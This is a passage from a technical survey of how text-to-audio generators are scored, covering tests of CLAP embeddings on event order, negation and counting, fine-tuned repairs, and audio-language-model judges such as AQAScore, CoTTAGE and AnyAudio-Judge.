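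A test on the same dataset is unlikely to expose such habits, because they hold there too. In RELATE, the training and test clips come from the same four generators and the captions from the same source. New listeners alone may lower a scorer's results. XACLE's organisers used different listeners for the test set, and Tsutsumi and colleagues' full system, a small audio-language model, fell from 0.674 on validation to 0.625 on the test. The official baseline also fell by 0.05. A new generator or a different style of prompt could lower results further, and training changes a generator until it is effectively a new one. Takano and colleagues leave tests on other data to future work. None of these teams trained a scorer on one collection of ratings and tested it on another, although a model trained on RELATE could be run on PAM and BATON without changes to either dataset.

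## Testing embeddings for event order, negation and number

Swap tests show which kinds of mismatch a score detects, whereas a correlation with listeners' ratings lumps them all together. Researchers take a clip with a true caption, change one element of the caption to make it false, and compute the clip's similarity to each version. If the true caption scores higher on nearly every clip, the score detects that kind of mistake. Differences in recording quality can't explain the result because the audio stays the same.

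| Element | True caption | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|
| Event order | "a dog barks, then a car starts" | "a car starts, then a dog barks" |
| Negation | "rain falls, with no thunder" | "rain falls, with thunder" |
| Number | "a dog barks twice" | "a dog barks three times" |
| Attribute binding | "a woman laughs while a baby cries" | "a baby laughs while a woman cries" |

A score that does not distinguish the two captions gets about half the items right. A useful control is an altered caption that names a different sound, such as "a cat meows, then a car starts". If the score doesn't fall there either, the model has failed to recognise the sounds, and the test provides little evidence about order.

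Best-of-N selection and preference pairs compare several clips for one prompt, rather than several captions for one clip. A test of a reward therefore also needs a second clip that matches the altered caption, to check whether each caption scores higher with its own clip than with the other.

### Swapped clauses and prepositions

Wu, Nieto and colleagues (2023) ran an early set of swap tests in *Audio-Text Models Do Not Yet Leverage Natural Language*. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who built LAION-CLAP.) They trained two models with the same contrastive loss on the same 123,000 pairs. The baseline, modeled on the leading entries in a 2022 audio-retrieval contest, pools the audio encoder's output over time and passes the result through a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that does not model sequence. The other model replaces these steps with a small transformer for each encoder.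 One receives the audio in one-second chunks and the other receives the caption word by word, both with position information.

The baseline relied very little on grammar. When Wu, Nieto and colleagues reduced the training captions to nouns and verbs, the share of AudioCaps captions that retrieved their own clip among the top ten results fell only from 79.8 to 79.6 per cent. On Clotho it rose from 50.5 to 52.4 per cent. Replacing "then" with "as" in the test captions, which turns a sequence into simultaneous sounds, lowered top-ten retrieval only from 86.3 to 84.4 per cent.

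They then swapped the clauses on either side of words such as "before" and "then", so that "Two cars drive past before a distant semi truck honks" became "A distant semi truck honks before two cars drive past". The baseline ranked the original clip first slightly more often with the reversed caption than with the original one. The transformer did better than the baseline on the original captions, but its score fell 27 points on the reversed ones, so it had learned something about order.

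A stricter test replaced "before" with "after", or the reverse, in 176 captions and left the clauses in place. The true caption scored higher about 50 per cent of the time with the baseline and 55 per cent with the transformer. With so few captions, the standard error is nearly 4 percentage points, so the transformer's result is hardly distinguishable from guessing.

That seems odd after a 27-point drop. The results probably differ because swapping clauses changes which sound the caption mentions first, while replacing the preposition does not. A model that had only learned to expect sounds in the order the caption mentions them would do much worse when the clauses were swapped, but score 50 per cent on the preposition test. Order of mention is a good rule for "then", "followed by" and "before", which make up about 96 per cent of the order words in the clause-swap test, but it usually fails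 for "after". A test of how well a reward captures order therefore needs plenty of prompts with "after".

Wu, Nieto and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few examples of event order, since "before" and "after" each appeared in less than 1 per cent of the captions. They joined AudioCaps clips in pairs, linked the captions with an order word, and added 50,000 of these pairs to the training set. The transformer's result rose by 13 points, to about 68 per cent, while the baseline stayed at 51. Both models used the contrastive loss, so the loss alone does not make a model insensitive to order; architecture and data also matter.

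The transformer handled order better but did worse at ordinary retrieval. On AudioCaps, it ranked the right clip in the top ten for 68.5 per cent of captions, or 73.0 per cent with the extra pairs, compared with about 79 per cent for the baseline. It may have needed more data, but a developer who wants one score for both sound content and order can't assume that the two improve together.

### CompA and its three scores

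Ghosh, Seth and colleagues (2023), in *CompA*, built a benchmark that tests both directions, choosing the caption for a clip and the clip for a caption. CompA-Order has 400 items, cut mostly from real recordings in AudioSet. CompA-Attribute has 200 items on attribute binding, with synthetic audio that experts checked. A basic item has two clips, $A_0$ and $A_1$, with matching captions $C_0$ and $C_1$ that contain the same words in a different order. With $s(C,A)$ for the similarity of a caption and a clip, the item earns

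- the text score if each clip is more similar to its own caption: $s(C_0,A_0) > s(C_1,A_0)$ and $s(C_1,A_1) > s(C_0,A_1)$;
- the audio score if each caption is more similar to its own clip: $s(C_0,A_0) > s(C_0,A_1)$ and $s(C_1,A_1) > s(C_1,A_0)$;
- the group score if all four inequalities hold.

If the four similarities were independent random numbers, each inequality would hold half the time. The two inequalities in the text score share no terms, so both would hold with probability 1/4, and the same is true of the audio score. The group score requires both matching similarities to exceed both mismatched ones. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings of the four numbers, so its probability is 1/6, or 16.7 per cent.

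A quarter of the CompA-Order items have a third pair, in which the two sounds occur together. Chance on the text or audio score for these items is 1/27, because three choices among three options must all be right. This lowers average chance over the benchmark to 19.7 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues list 16.67 per cent as chance for the group score on CompA-Order, but that figure is correct only for items with two pairs. The same reasoning gives 1/60 for items with three pairs and about 12.9 per cent overall.

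A score that ignores order does much worse than these baselines. Suppose clip A is a clearer recording than clip B, and the similarities (invented here) are as follows.

| | Clip A (dog, then car) | Clip B (car, then dog) |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog barks, then a car starts" | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| "a car starts, then a dog barks" | 0.41 | 0.34 |

Both captions are more similar to clip A, so one of them is matched to the wrong clip and the audio score is 0. Both clips are more similar to the dog-first caption, so the text score is also 0. Both scores are 0 whenever the similarity is the sum of one number for the clip and one for the caption, because a text score of 1 would require each caption's number to be larger than the other's, which is impossible. Two of the four individual comparisons are still correct, so a group score near zero points to insensitivity to order rather than a consistent preference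 for the wrong order.

Kuan and colleagues ran CompA on the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints they had compared with listeners. All figures are percentages, and the human results come from Ghosh and colleagues.

| LAION-CLAP training data | Order: text | Order: audio | Order: group | Attribute: text | Attribute: audio | Attribute: group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 630k | 21.5 | 9.25 | 4.5 | 35.5 | 17.3 | 11.2 |
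| 630k, AudioSet | 19.5 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 34.5 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| 630k, music, AudioSet | 14.75 | 7.5 | 2.25 | 37.1 | 11.2 | 9.1 |
| 630k, music, speech, AudioSet | 15.25 | 4.5 | 1.75 | 31.0 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| 630k, music, speech | 17.5 | 5.25 | 2.5 | 34.5 | 9.1 | 7.6 |
| Chance | 19.7 | 19.7 | 12.9 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |
| People | 90.6 | 91.2 | 87.4 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 79.8 |

On event order, the checkpoints behave much like the invented example. Their audio scores are lower than their text scores, probably because two recordings differ in many ways that affect the cosine, while two captions with the same words differ very little. This is a problem for rewards, which are used to choose between clips. If one clip of each pair usually wins under both captions, LAION-CLAP picks the right clip about half the time, rather than being wrong nine times out of ten, and its score provides no information about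 order.

Attribute binding looks slightly better, with text scores above chance but audio and group scores still below it. A baby's laugh sounds different from a woman's, so a model can solve some of these items by recognising sounds. An audio-language model used as a judge does better on both halves of the benchmark, with a group score of up to 45.75 per cent on order in Kuan and colleagues' test.

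*Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following* (Kuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that a generated clip can get a high similarity score even if its events are in reverse order, so training on such a score does little to make a generator get the order right.

### Negation

Prompts such as "rain without thunder" are fairly common, but ordinary captions rarely mention what is missing from a recording. In *The Sound of Absence*, Kuan and Lee (2026) built NegEval-Audio, a benchmark for negation, from the AudioCaps and Clotho test sets. A language model listed the sounds in each caption and proposed others that would be plausible in the same scene. An audio-language model then checked that the proposed sounds were absent from the clip. A human annotator reviewed 460 of these checks and agreed with 445.

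In the multiple-choice half of the benchmark, a model gets one clip and four captions, and the caption most similar to the clip counts as its answer. When the right answer describes sounds present in an AudioCaps clip, the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints choose it 74 to 85 per cent of the time. When the right answer states that a sound is absent, they choose it 0.3 to 1.1 per cent of the time on AudioCaps and 1.9 to 7.1 per cent on Clotho. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

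Results so far below chance need a systematic cause. The right answer negates a sound that isn't in the clip, while a wrong answer can negate one that is. A score that measures only whether the named sound is in the clip, regardless of "no", will then be higher for the wrong answer almost every time. The near-zero figures therefore partly reflect how Kuan and Lee constructed the answer options.

Their retrieval test shows a milder effect. Across eight models, adding a phrase such as "with no human speech" to each caption reduced the average share of captions that retrieved their own clip first from 34.1 to 26.1 per cent on AudioCaps and from 16.1 to 14.4 per cent on Clotho. The longer wording may account for some of that drop.

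The cleanest evidence, and the closest to how a reward works, comes from 1,000 pairs of clips that Kuan and Lee mixed from ESC-50, a collection of five-second clips in 50 sound classes. Both clips in a pair contain the same two sounds, but one adds a third, such as thunder, and the other adds a filler of similar loudness. When the caption asked for the third sound, LAION-CLAP scored the clip containing it 0.072 higher on average. When the caption ruled that sound out, the same clip still scored 0.018 higher, though it should have scored lower. Negation thus reduced the preference by about three quarters, but best-of-N selection on "rain with no thunder" would tend to pick clips with thunder.

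The text encoder is at least partly responsible. Kuan and Lee measured how close a caption with "no thunder" is to the same caption with "thunder", on a scale where 0 is an unrelated caption and 1 is a paraphrase. The result was 1.07, so the caption with the opposite meaning was as close as a paraphrase. Negating a sound moved the text vector only 30 per cent as far as replacing one sound with another.

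They also tried a repair that needs no training. It subtracts part of the unwanted sound's vector from the caption's vector:

$$\mathbf{e}^* = \mathbf{e}_{\text{caption}} - \lambda\,\mathbf{e}_{\text{unwanted}}$$

For ranking clips, this is the same as subtracting $\lambda$ times the score for "thunder" from the score for the whole prompt. With $\lambda = 0.2$, average multiple-choice accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.5 points for the LAION-CLAP checkpoints and rose by 10 to 11 points for WAVE, an embedding model built on a multimodal language model. Retrieval hardly improved.

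A rough calculation from the ESC-50 averages suggests that $\lambda = 0.2$ may be a little too weak. If the thunder clip leads by 0.072 under the description "thunder", as it does under the caption that asks for thunder, the subtraction removes 0.014 of its unwanted 0.018 lead. A $\lambda$ above 0.25 would put the other clip ahead on average, but a larger $\lambda$ also distorts the rest of the prompt. Either way, the developer needs a way to find the negated sound in each prompt.

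The other option is to train on negated captions. *Towards Effective Negation Modeling in Joint Audio-Text Models for Music* (2026) trains a CLAP model from scratch on tag-based captions. One method negates a single tag in some training captions. Another adds a term to the contrastive loss that uses a version of the caption with every tag negated.

### Number

There is little direct evidence on counting. In the one relevant test in the original CLAP paper, Elizalde and colleagues compared each recording of 0 to 10 speakers with a text label for each possible number. CLAP chose correctly 17.9 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 9 per cent if all 11 answers were equally common. Their best version trained on labelled examples of the task reached 77.8 per cent, so the audio contains enough information to estimate the number, but the similarity to a text label captures little of it.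 Counting voices also differs from counting barks, because voices overlap and the listener has to tell them apart.

A test with hand claps is closer to how prompts use number. *Can Foundation Models Hear What Made That Sound?* (2026) gives CLAP 23 phrases to choose from, three of which describe single, double and triple claps. These phrases also differ in their other words, as in "a single hand clap" and "two hands clapping twice in quick succession", so a correct choice could depend on those words instead of the number.

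*Listen, Think, and Understand* (2023) has a better design, though it tests a language model that answers in text. It varies how many ESC-50 clips of the same class a recording contains, asks the model how often the sound occurs, and finds that the answers rise with the number of clips for many classes. It also notes that some sounds, such as a passing train with its many clicks, have no natural count. A developer could test CLAP on similar recordings of sounds with clear boundaries, such as barks or knocks, by scoring each recording against captions that differ only in the number. Until someone runs such a test, it would be unwise to rely on a similarity score to tell whether a recording contains "three knocks".

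### Why embeddings miss structure

Average pooling over time discards the order of an encoder's vectors. If a bark has the vector $\mathbf{d}$ and a car has the vector $\mathbf{c}$, the average is $(\mathbf{d}+\mathbf{c})/2$ whichever comes first. Real encoders can still retain some information about order, because the vector for each moment also depends on the surrounding audio. Averaging also obscures the number of events, because the average reflects roughly how much of the clip a sound fills, and one long bark can fill as much as three short ones.

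LAION-CLAP makes this worse by repeating short clips, so the encoder receives a three-second clip with one bark as three barks. A five-second clip of a dog and then a car becomes dog, car, dog, car, which also contains a car followed by a dog. Developers whose models generate short clips should pad them with silence instead, or at least check how much doing so changes the scores.

In any case, the training captions do little to make the model preserve order. In Wu, Nieto and colleagues' training data, "then" and "followed by" each appeared in about 7 per cent of captions, and Ghosh and colleagues report that most of LAION's collection describes only one sound per clip. Training on captions made from AudioSet labels may even lead LAION-CLAP to disregard order, because the labels don't record it.

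The contrastive loss doesn't correct this either, because the mismatched captions in a batch nearly always name different sounds. Standard benchmarks also fail to expose the weakness. When Ghosh and colleagues shuffled the words in test captions, CLAP's top-one retrieval rate fell by only 4 percentage points on average.

### Repairs and how well they transfer

Most of the repairs train the model on reversed captions or reversed audio. Ghosh and colleagues built CompA-CLAP by fine-tuning their own CLAP model twice. That model has a stronger text encoder than LAION-CLAP and was trained on about 661,000 pairs. In the hard-negative stage, GPT-4 wrote three false captions for each clip by swapping events, prepositions or attributes, and the loss treated them as mismatches for that clip. The modular stage used 251,000 synthetic clips, each made by joining or overlaying up to four single sounds.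 Each clip had several true captions, some covering only part of the scene, and several false ones.

| Model | CompA-Order, group score | CompA-Attribute, group score |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Ghosh and colleagues' CLAP, before fine-tuning | 11.5% | 14.75% |
| Hard-negative stage only | 21.25% | 13.0% |
| Modular stage only | 20.2% | 11.35% |
| CompA-CLAP (both stages) | 33.85% | 15.1% |

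Fine-tuning nearly tripled the group score on order and left ordinary retrieval about as good as before. It hardly changed the score on attribute binding, where CompA-CLAP is still below chance. Most of the improvement over LAION-CLAP on binding came from the new encoders and data, before fine-tuning.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *T-CLAP*, fine-tuned LAION-CLAP itself. They joined ESC-50 sounds into 50,000 ten-second clips and wrote a true and a reversed caption for each. They also had a language model write reversed captions for AudioCaps and Clotho. To the usual contrastive loss they added a term, with a weight of 0.5, that compares only these two captions:

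$$L_t = -\sum_i \log \frac{e^{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_i}}{e^{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\mathbf{t}_i}+e^{\mathbf{a}_i\cdot\hat{\mathbf{t}}_i}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{t}}_i$ is the vector of the reversed caption. A model that can't distinguish the two captions has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69, per clip, however well it recognises the sounds.

In a test where chance is 50 per cent, the share of clips that scored higher with the true caption than with the reversed one rose from 56.2 to 87.2 per cent. The share of captions that scored higher with the right clip than with a reversed clip rose from 53.2 to 72.0 per cent. The second figure matters more for a reward, and it is more trustworthy because the caption is the same for both clips, so its style can't help the model choose. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the language model's reversed captions had recognisable patterns, such as frequent use of "first",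 and that a model could overfit to them. They mixed in the joined clips for this reason, but style may still have helped the model choose between captions.

LAION-CLAP did little better than chance on this test even though the joined clips are 10 seconds long and need no repetition, so padding is not the main reason for its failure on order. T-CLAP learned order with MLP projection layers, which Wu, Nieto and colleagues' baseline failed to do even with 50,000 extra ordered pairs. The two models differ in their audio encoders and also in their training. The baseline was seldom trained on a clip together with its reversed caption, whereas T-CLAP had a reversed caption for every clip in the order-training data.

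Primus, Schmid and Widmer (2025), in *TACOS*, address pooling instead. They collected 12,358 recordings with 47,748 captions, each tied to a start and end time. Their model produces a vector about every 20 milliseconds, and the loss pulls each vector towards the caption for that moment. They tested whether the model could find when a named sound occurs in AudioSet recordings. On a detection measure where 100 is perfect, fine-tuning on whole-clip captions raised the score from 4.6 to 12.4, and fine-tuning on timed captions raised it to 18.0. A detector trained on AudioSet's own timed labels reached 54.3. The test doesn't include reversed captions, so it is unclear how much timed training would improve a single similarity score for "a dog barks, then a car starts".

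In *Temporal Enhancement of Contrastive Audio-Language Models*, Sinha, Migozzi and colleagues (2024) describe the repair that needs the least training. They retrained about 10 per cent of the original CLAP's parameters, using only ESC-50. The model first learned to tell one sound from two, then to tell a sequence from its reversal and from the same sounds overlaid. (They also call their model T-CLAP, but it is unrelated to Yuan and colleagues' model.) On their order test, the retrained model scored 54.6 per cent, against 33.3 for the original CLAP. Its accuracy on single sounds fell from 81.2 to 75.1 per cent.

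Sinha and colleagues ran the same tests on CompA-CLAP. It scored 54.5 per cent on the order test, against 34.9 for LAION-CLAP, so its training did help on a test that another team had built. Its lead shrank when the prompts were worded in unfamiliar ways, with CompA-CLAP scoring 36.8 per cent, the retrained CLAP 32.5 and LAION-CLAP 26.4. These scores may be unreliable, though. Each test has a version that should be easier, because it accepts one correct sound instead of requiring all of them, yet several models score lower on it. That should be impossible if the two versions otherwise match.

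Ghosh and colleagues found similar limits in their own results. CompA-CLAP did worse on prepositions missing from its training data, sounds rare in AudioSet and events that sound alike, such as two human noises. All three are likely to come up in real prompts. CompA-Order and much of CompA-CLAP's training audio also come from the same timed subset of AudioSet, so the model's scores on that benchmark probably overstate its ability.

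The best evidence from outside the constructed tests comes from a listening experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who trained the generator AudioLDM with different CLAP models as its text encoder and had people rate the results. The rating for correct timing was 2.8 with LAION-CLAP and 3.8 with T-CLAP, while overall quality rose only from 3.5 to 3.7. T-CLAP had also trained on 1.9 million additional pairs, which may have helped, but the larger gain on timing suggests that the reversed captions helped too.

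That experiment used T-CLAP to encode prompts, but a reward must rank several attempts at one prompt, which is harder. Those attempts may contain faint, overlapping or half-formed events, unlike clips that researchers have joined from clean recordings. BATON's three-event pairs would be a good test of this ability. If T-CLAP or CompA-CLAP can't clearly beat the 57 to 62 per cent of those pairs that ordinary LAION-CLAP checkpoints get right, their gains on constructed tests are of little use for training a generator.

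## Asking an audio-language model whether the audio matches

An audio-language model can get about 68 per cent of BATON's three-event pairs right without training for the task, compared with 57 to 62 per cent for LAION-CLAP checkpoints. The same model does little better than guessing if the developer gives it both clips and asks which one fits the prompt. How a developer gets a score from a judge can matter as much as which judge they choose.

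### Ratings, captions and the probability of "yes"

The most obvious method is to give the judge the clip and the prompt and ask for a rating, say from 0 to 10. Another is to have it describe the clip, then compare the description with the prompt. *AudioX* (2025) uses this second method to test generators. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Pro annotates each clip without access to the prompt, then compares its annotations with the prompt. This keeps the prompt from influencing the description, but any sound the description leaves out will count as missing.

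AQAScore, the method that Kuan and colleagues propose, uses a yes-or-no question: "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the prompt. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word before it produces one, and AQAScore uses those probabilities instead of the answer itself. With $s_{\text{yes}}$ and $s_{\text{no}}$ for the logarithms of the probabilities of "Yes" and "No",

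$$\text{AQAScore} = \frac{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{s_{\text{yes}}}+e^{s_{\text{no}}}}$$

Suppose for one clip the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.63, "No" 0.27 and all other words 0.10. The score is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.27), or 0.70. For a second clip the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are 0.54 and 0.36, so the score is 0.60. The model would answer "Yes" for both clips, but AQAScore ranks the first one higher.

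Kuan and colleagues compared the three methods using Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. In the pair tests, the rating judge chose directly between the two clips instead of giving ratings, and the caption method chose between two descriptions. The last row shows the best result in each column from the five LAION-CLAP checkpoints.

| Method | RELATE, Spearman | PAM, Spearman | RELATE pairs correct | BATON pairs correct, two events | BATON pairs correct, three events |
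|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" (AQAScore) | 0.556 | 0.589 | 77.6% | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| Rating or direct choice | 0.397 | 0.395 | 61.0% | 55.8% | 54.3% |
| Caption, then comparison | 0.409 | 0.429 | 67.1% | 46.1% | 38.2% |
| Best LAION-CLAP checkpoint | 0.432 | 0.477 | 76.0% | 69.0% | 61.9% |

The judge's ratings agree with listeners less well than CLAP's scores do. A stronger commercial model doesn't solve the problem, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings reached only 0.388 on RELATE and 0.293 on PAM. Kuan and colleagues could not compute AQAScore for Gemini because they had no access to its probabilities.

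The caption method's 38.2 per cent is too far below 50 to come from guessing. The judge may have given many answers in the wrong format, which would count as errors, but the paper does not explain the figure.

### Why the probability ranks clips better

Ratings produce ties, and tied ratings, like similarity scores clipped to zero, give best-of-N selection and GRPO nothing to work with.

In the normal model used earlier for best-of-N selection, if a continuous score correlates with adherence at 0.56, reducing it to two values lowers the correlation to 0.45 when each value covers half the clips and to 0.33 when the higher value covers nine clips in ten. The gain from choosing the best of eight clips falls much more sharply. In the second case, it drops from 0.80 standard deviations to 0.11, because selection does little more than avoid the worst clips.

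The published correlations suggest that the ratings really were this coarse. At these levels of agreement, Spearman's coefficient is about 1.4 to 1.5 times Kendall's when the scores have almost no ties. It is 1.22 times Kendall's when the scores take only two values, assuming the usual version of Kendall's coefficient, which corrects for ties. On RELATE, the ratio is 1.40 for AQAScore and 1.23 for the same model's ratings, so the model probably gave most clips one of two ratings, although it had a scale from 0 to 10.

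Results on BATON support the same conclusion. When Kuan and colleagues asked for a verdict on whether each clip matched its prompt, all five open models had an AUC of 0.50 on both two-event and three-event prompts, which is the score a judge gets if it accepts nearly every clip or rejects nearly every clip.

A model's probability of answering "yes" can track listeners' ratings even when the ratings it gives barely do. The ratings from the reasoning version of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model from NVIDIA, had a correlation with listeners' ratings of only 0.122 on RELATE and 0.053 on PAM. Using its probability of "yes" instead raised the correlations to 0.474 and 0.587.

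A developer could also ask the model for a rating and average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. Kuan and colleagues did not test this, so some of AQAScore's advantage may come from the simpler question rather than the continuous score.

### Where AQAScore beats CLAP and where it does not

AQAScore's lead over CLAP is large when the comparison pools clips from many prompts, but much smaller between clips for the same prompt. On RELATE, AQAScore has a pooled correlation of 0.556, against 0.364 for the LAION-CLAP checkpoint that gets 76.0 per cent of pairs right. AQAScore gets 77.6 per cent right, a difference of about seven pairs out of roughly 420. On BATON's two-event prompts, AQAScore's AUC is 0.69 and CLAP's is at most 0.58, but the gap on same-prompt pairs is 2 points. Much of AQAScore's advantage therefore seems to come from putting different prompts on a common scale,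 which doesn't help with best-of-N selection.

The judge has a clear advantage on event order. It leads by 6 points on BATON's three-event pairs. On CompA-Order, its group score is 45.75 per cent, compared with 33.85 for CompA-CLAP and 4.5 for the best LAION-CLAP checkpoint. On the audio score, which is closest to what a reward does, the judge gets 52.0 per cent and people get 91.2. On attribute binding, the judge's group score is 24.9 per cent, where chance is 16.7.

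These results depend on the version of the model. Audio Flamingo 3's chat version, which NVIDIA tuned further for conversation, scored 0.389 on RELATE and 0.435 on PAM, compared with 0.508 and 0.538 for the base version. The chat version's group score was 14.0 per cent on CompA-Order, about chance level, and 4.1 per cent on attribute binding, well below chance. Kuan and colleagues suggest that chat tuning pushes the probabilities towards extremes and so removes fine distinctions, but they did not test that explanation, and they had separate versions of only one model family. The risk is still worth checking for, because people often download the chat version.

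AQAScore was also not consistently the best method on FENSE and BRACE, two benchmarks that test whether a method can choose the better of two captions for a clip. On the AudioCaps part of FENSE, AQAScore chose correctly 84.1 per cent of the time, while the smaller 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 84.6 per cent when asked for its choice directly. On the AudioCaps part of BRACE's main test, the best CLAP checkpoint scored 73.0 per cent and AQAScore scored 69.5 per cent.

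Most of that loss came from pairs with one human caption and one machine caption. AQAScore scored "Man speaks, engine starts, then more speech, silence, clicking" higher than "A man speaks and runs a machine", but people preferred the second. This disagreement over caption style matters little for a reward, which compares clips under one fixed prompt. BRACE also has pairs of captions in which one names a sound that isn't in the clip. AQAScore scored the accurate caption higher in 98.7 per cent of the AudioCaps pairs, compared with at most 91.8 per cent for CLAP.

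### CoTTAGE: reasons first, then a rating

Another way to improve a judge is to train it on listeners' ratings. In *Cottage*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to write a short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 5, and named the resulting model CoTTAGE. It can rate either relevance to the prompt or sound quality. For sound quality, they collected five new ratings for each of 10,362 clips. Neither relevance ratings nor the scores from an existing aesthetics predictor correlated above 0.34 with these quality ratings, which supports treating relevance and quality as separate targets.

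For relevance, they used the same 10,362 clips (2,862 from RELATE and 7,500 from XACLE) with their existing ratings. These ratings had no written explanations, so they used Gemini 3.1 Pro to generate them. Gemini received the clip, the prompt and the listeners' average rating, and had to write reasoning that led to that rating without mentioning that it had been given it. This keeps the explanation consistent with the rating, but it can lead Gemini to invent a fault when listeners gave a low rating for a reason it could not detect.

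After supervised training on these explanations came reinforcement learning. For each clip $i$ the judge writes eight explanations, each ending in a rating. The training method compares one of these ratings, $s$, with the mean rating $\mu_j$ of another clip $j$ in the batch, and converts the difference into a probability that clip $i$ is better:

$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

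$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$ are the standard deviations of the two clips' ratings. The paper adds a small constant under the root to avoid division by zero. The judge's reward is $\sqrt{p}$ if listeners preferred clip $i$ and $\sqrt{1-p}$ if they preferred clip $j$.

Suppose the rating is 3.8, the other clip's mean is 3.2, and the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4. The square root of the summed variances is 0.5, so $p = \Phi(1.2) = 0.88$. The reward is 0.94 if listeners agree and 0.34 if they do not. If the standard deviations were three times as large, $p$ would be 0.66 and the rewards would be 0.81 and 0.59. A judge whose ratings vary more therefore receives a smaller reward when listeners agree with it and a larger one when they do not.

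The table gives Spearman correlations with listeners' relevance ratings. PAM and Clotho played no part in training.

| | XACLE | RELATE | PAM | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-CLAP | 0.398 | 0.411 | 0.488 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.489 | 0.423 | 0.442 | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, untrained | 0.153 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.301 |
| CoTTAGE, supervised training only | 0.572 | 0.516 | 0.590 | 0.531 |
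| CoTTAGE | 0.652 | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.602 |

CoTTAGE scores higher than the two XACLE teams discussed earlier, which reached 0.614 and 0.625 on the contest's test set. It also does well on PAM and Clotho, whose ratings come from other listeners, so it has learned more than the habits of one group of raters. However, PAM is partly familiar to it, since PAM shares AudioCaps prompts and two generators with RELATE. CoTTAGE can still improve, because the agreement between listeners that Lin and colleagues report implies that a perfect judge would reach a correlation of roughly 0.87 with the averaged ratings.

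The untrained model is a misleading baseline because its 0.047 on RELATE comes from asking for reasons and then a rating. The same model, still untrained, reaches 0.556 when used with AQAScore, which is better than CoTTAGE after supervised training (0.516) and not far below the finished judge (0.591). On PAM, the finished judge's lead over AQAScore is larger, at 0.07. Lin and colleagues did not include AQAScore in their comparison, and the two groups' data may differ slightly, but most of the apparent gain on RELATE seems to come from fixing a bad way of asking the model for a score.

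Unlike CoTTAGE, AQAScore cannot explain its scores. Three annotators compared explanations for 50 PAM clips without knowing which model had written them. Excluding ties, they preferred CoTTAGE's explanations of relevance over the untrained model's in 75.7 per cent of comparisons, and over the supervised version's in 55.1 per cent.

Lin and colleagues did not use CoTTAGE as a reward, and they warn that a generator trained against a single automatic metric may overfit to it. They also do not report how well CoTTAGE ranks several clips for the same prompt, which a reward needs to do. The reinforcement learning compares clips across a batch, presumably for mostly different prompts, so its benefit might again be smaller for this kind of ranking.

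### AnyAudio-Judge: a list of criteria

A single question about a long prompt forces the judge to weigh all its parts at once. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyAudio-Judge*, have a text-only language model split the prompt into $n$ yes-or-no criteria. The judge computes a probability of "yes" for each one, in the same way as AQAScore, and the final score is the average:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j^{\text{yes}}$$

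For the prompt "a dog barks, then a car starts", the criteria might be that a dog barks, that a car starts and that the bark comes first. A clip with the events reversed could score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20, for an average of 0.68. A developer can see from the third score that the order is wrong, but a generator in training receives only the average. With ten criteria, a complete failure on one lowers the average by at most 0.1.

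To train the judge, Li and colleagues built a corpus of 105,000 examples, with 30,000 each for speech, sound and music and 15,000 from films with mixed audio. Half pair a clip with its true caption. The rest use either another clip's caption or a caption in which a language model changed a detail, such as the order or number of events. A text-only model then labelled each criterion by comparing the true caption with the altered one. No one listened to the clips at this stage, so a sound that the original caption didn't mention could lead to a wrong label.

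The judge started as Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Captioner, a larger Alibaba model, and was fine-tuned to give an answer and a piece of evidence for each criterion. It was then trained with GRPO on 8,454 examples that it did not consistently get right. The reward gave a weight of 0.7 to accuracy on the criteria, 0.2 to the overall verdict, and 0.1 to correct formatting. Accuracy on the criteria was balanced between "yes" and "no" so that the judge could not raise its reward by always giving the same answer.

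On their own benchmark of 7,920 examples, half of them mismatched, accuracy on the English version rose in steps:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, one overall verdict | 64.2% |
| Base model, list of criteria | 76.8% |
| After supervised training | 83.8% |
| After GRPO | 84.5% |

Splitting the prompt into criteria helped weak judges most. The accuracy of Kimi-Audio, another open model, rose from 50.2 per cent, which is chance, to 70.8, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell slightly, from 77.7 to 77.3. The version with criteria also averages probabilities instead of using a single stated verdict, so part of the open models' improvement may have the same cause as AQAScore's advantage over ratings.

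Many of the benchmark's labels come from other automatic scores, which is a weakness. Li and colleagues kept real sound clips only if their CLAP similarity to the caption was at least 0.6, and used CLAP to confirm which generated sounds matched their prompts. A clip with its events in reverse order could pass that check and count as a match. Gemini filtered or labelled the music items, which may favour Gemini as a judge. The instructions for altering sound captions also forbid phrases such as "without X", so the benchmark barely tests negation.

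PAM is a better test because its ratings come from people. AnyAudio-Judge reached a Spearman correlation of 0.601, against 0.589 for AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. But Kuan and colleagues also tested other wordings, and asking whether "this recording" should "include" the events raised AQAScore to 0.602. On this evidence, using a larger model and 105,000 training examples worked no better than rewording the question. PAM's captions are short, though, and splitting a prompt into criteria should matter more for long ones.

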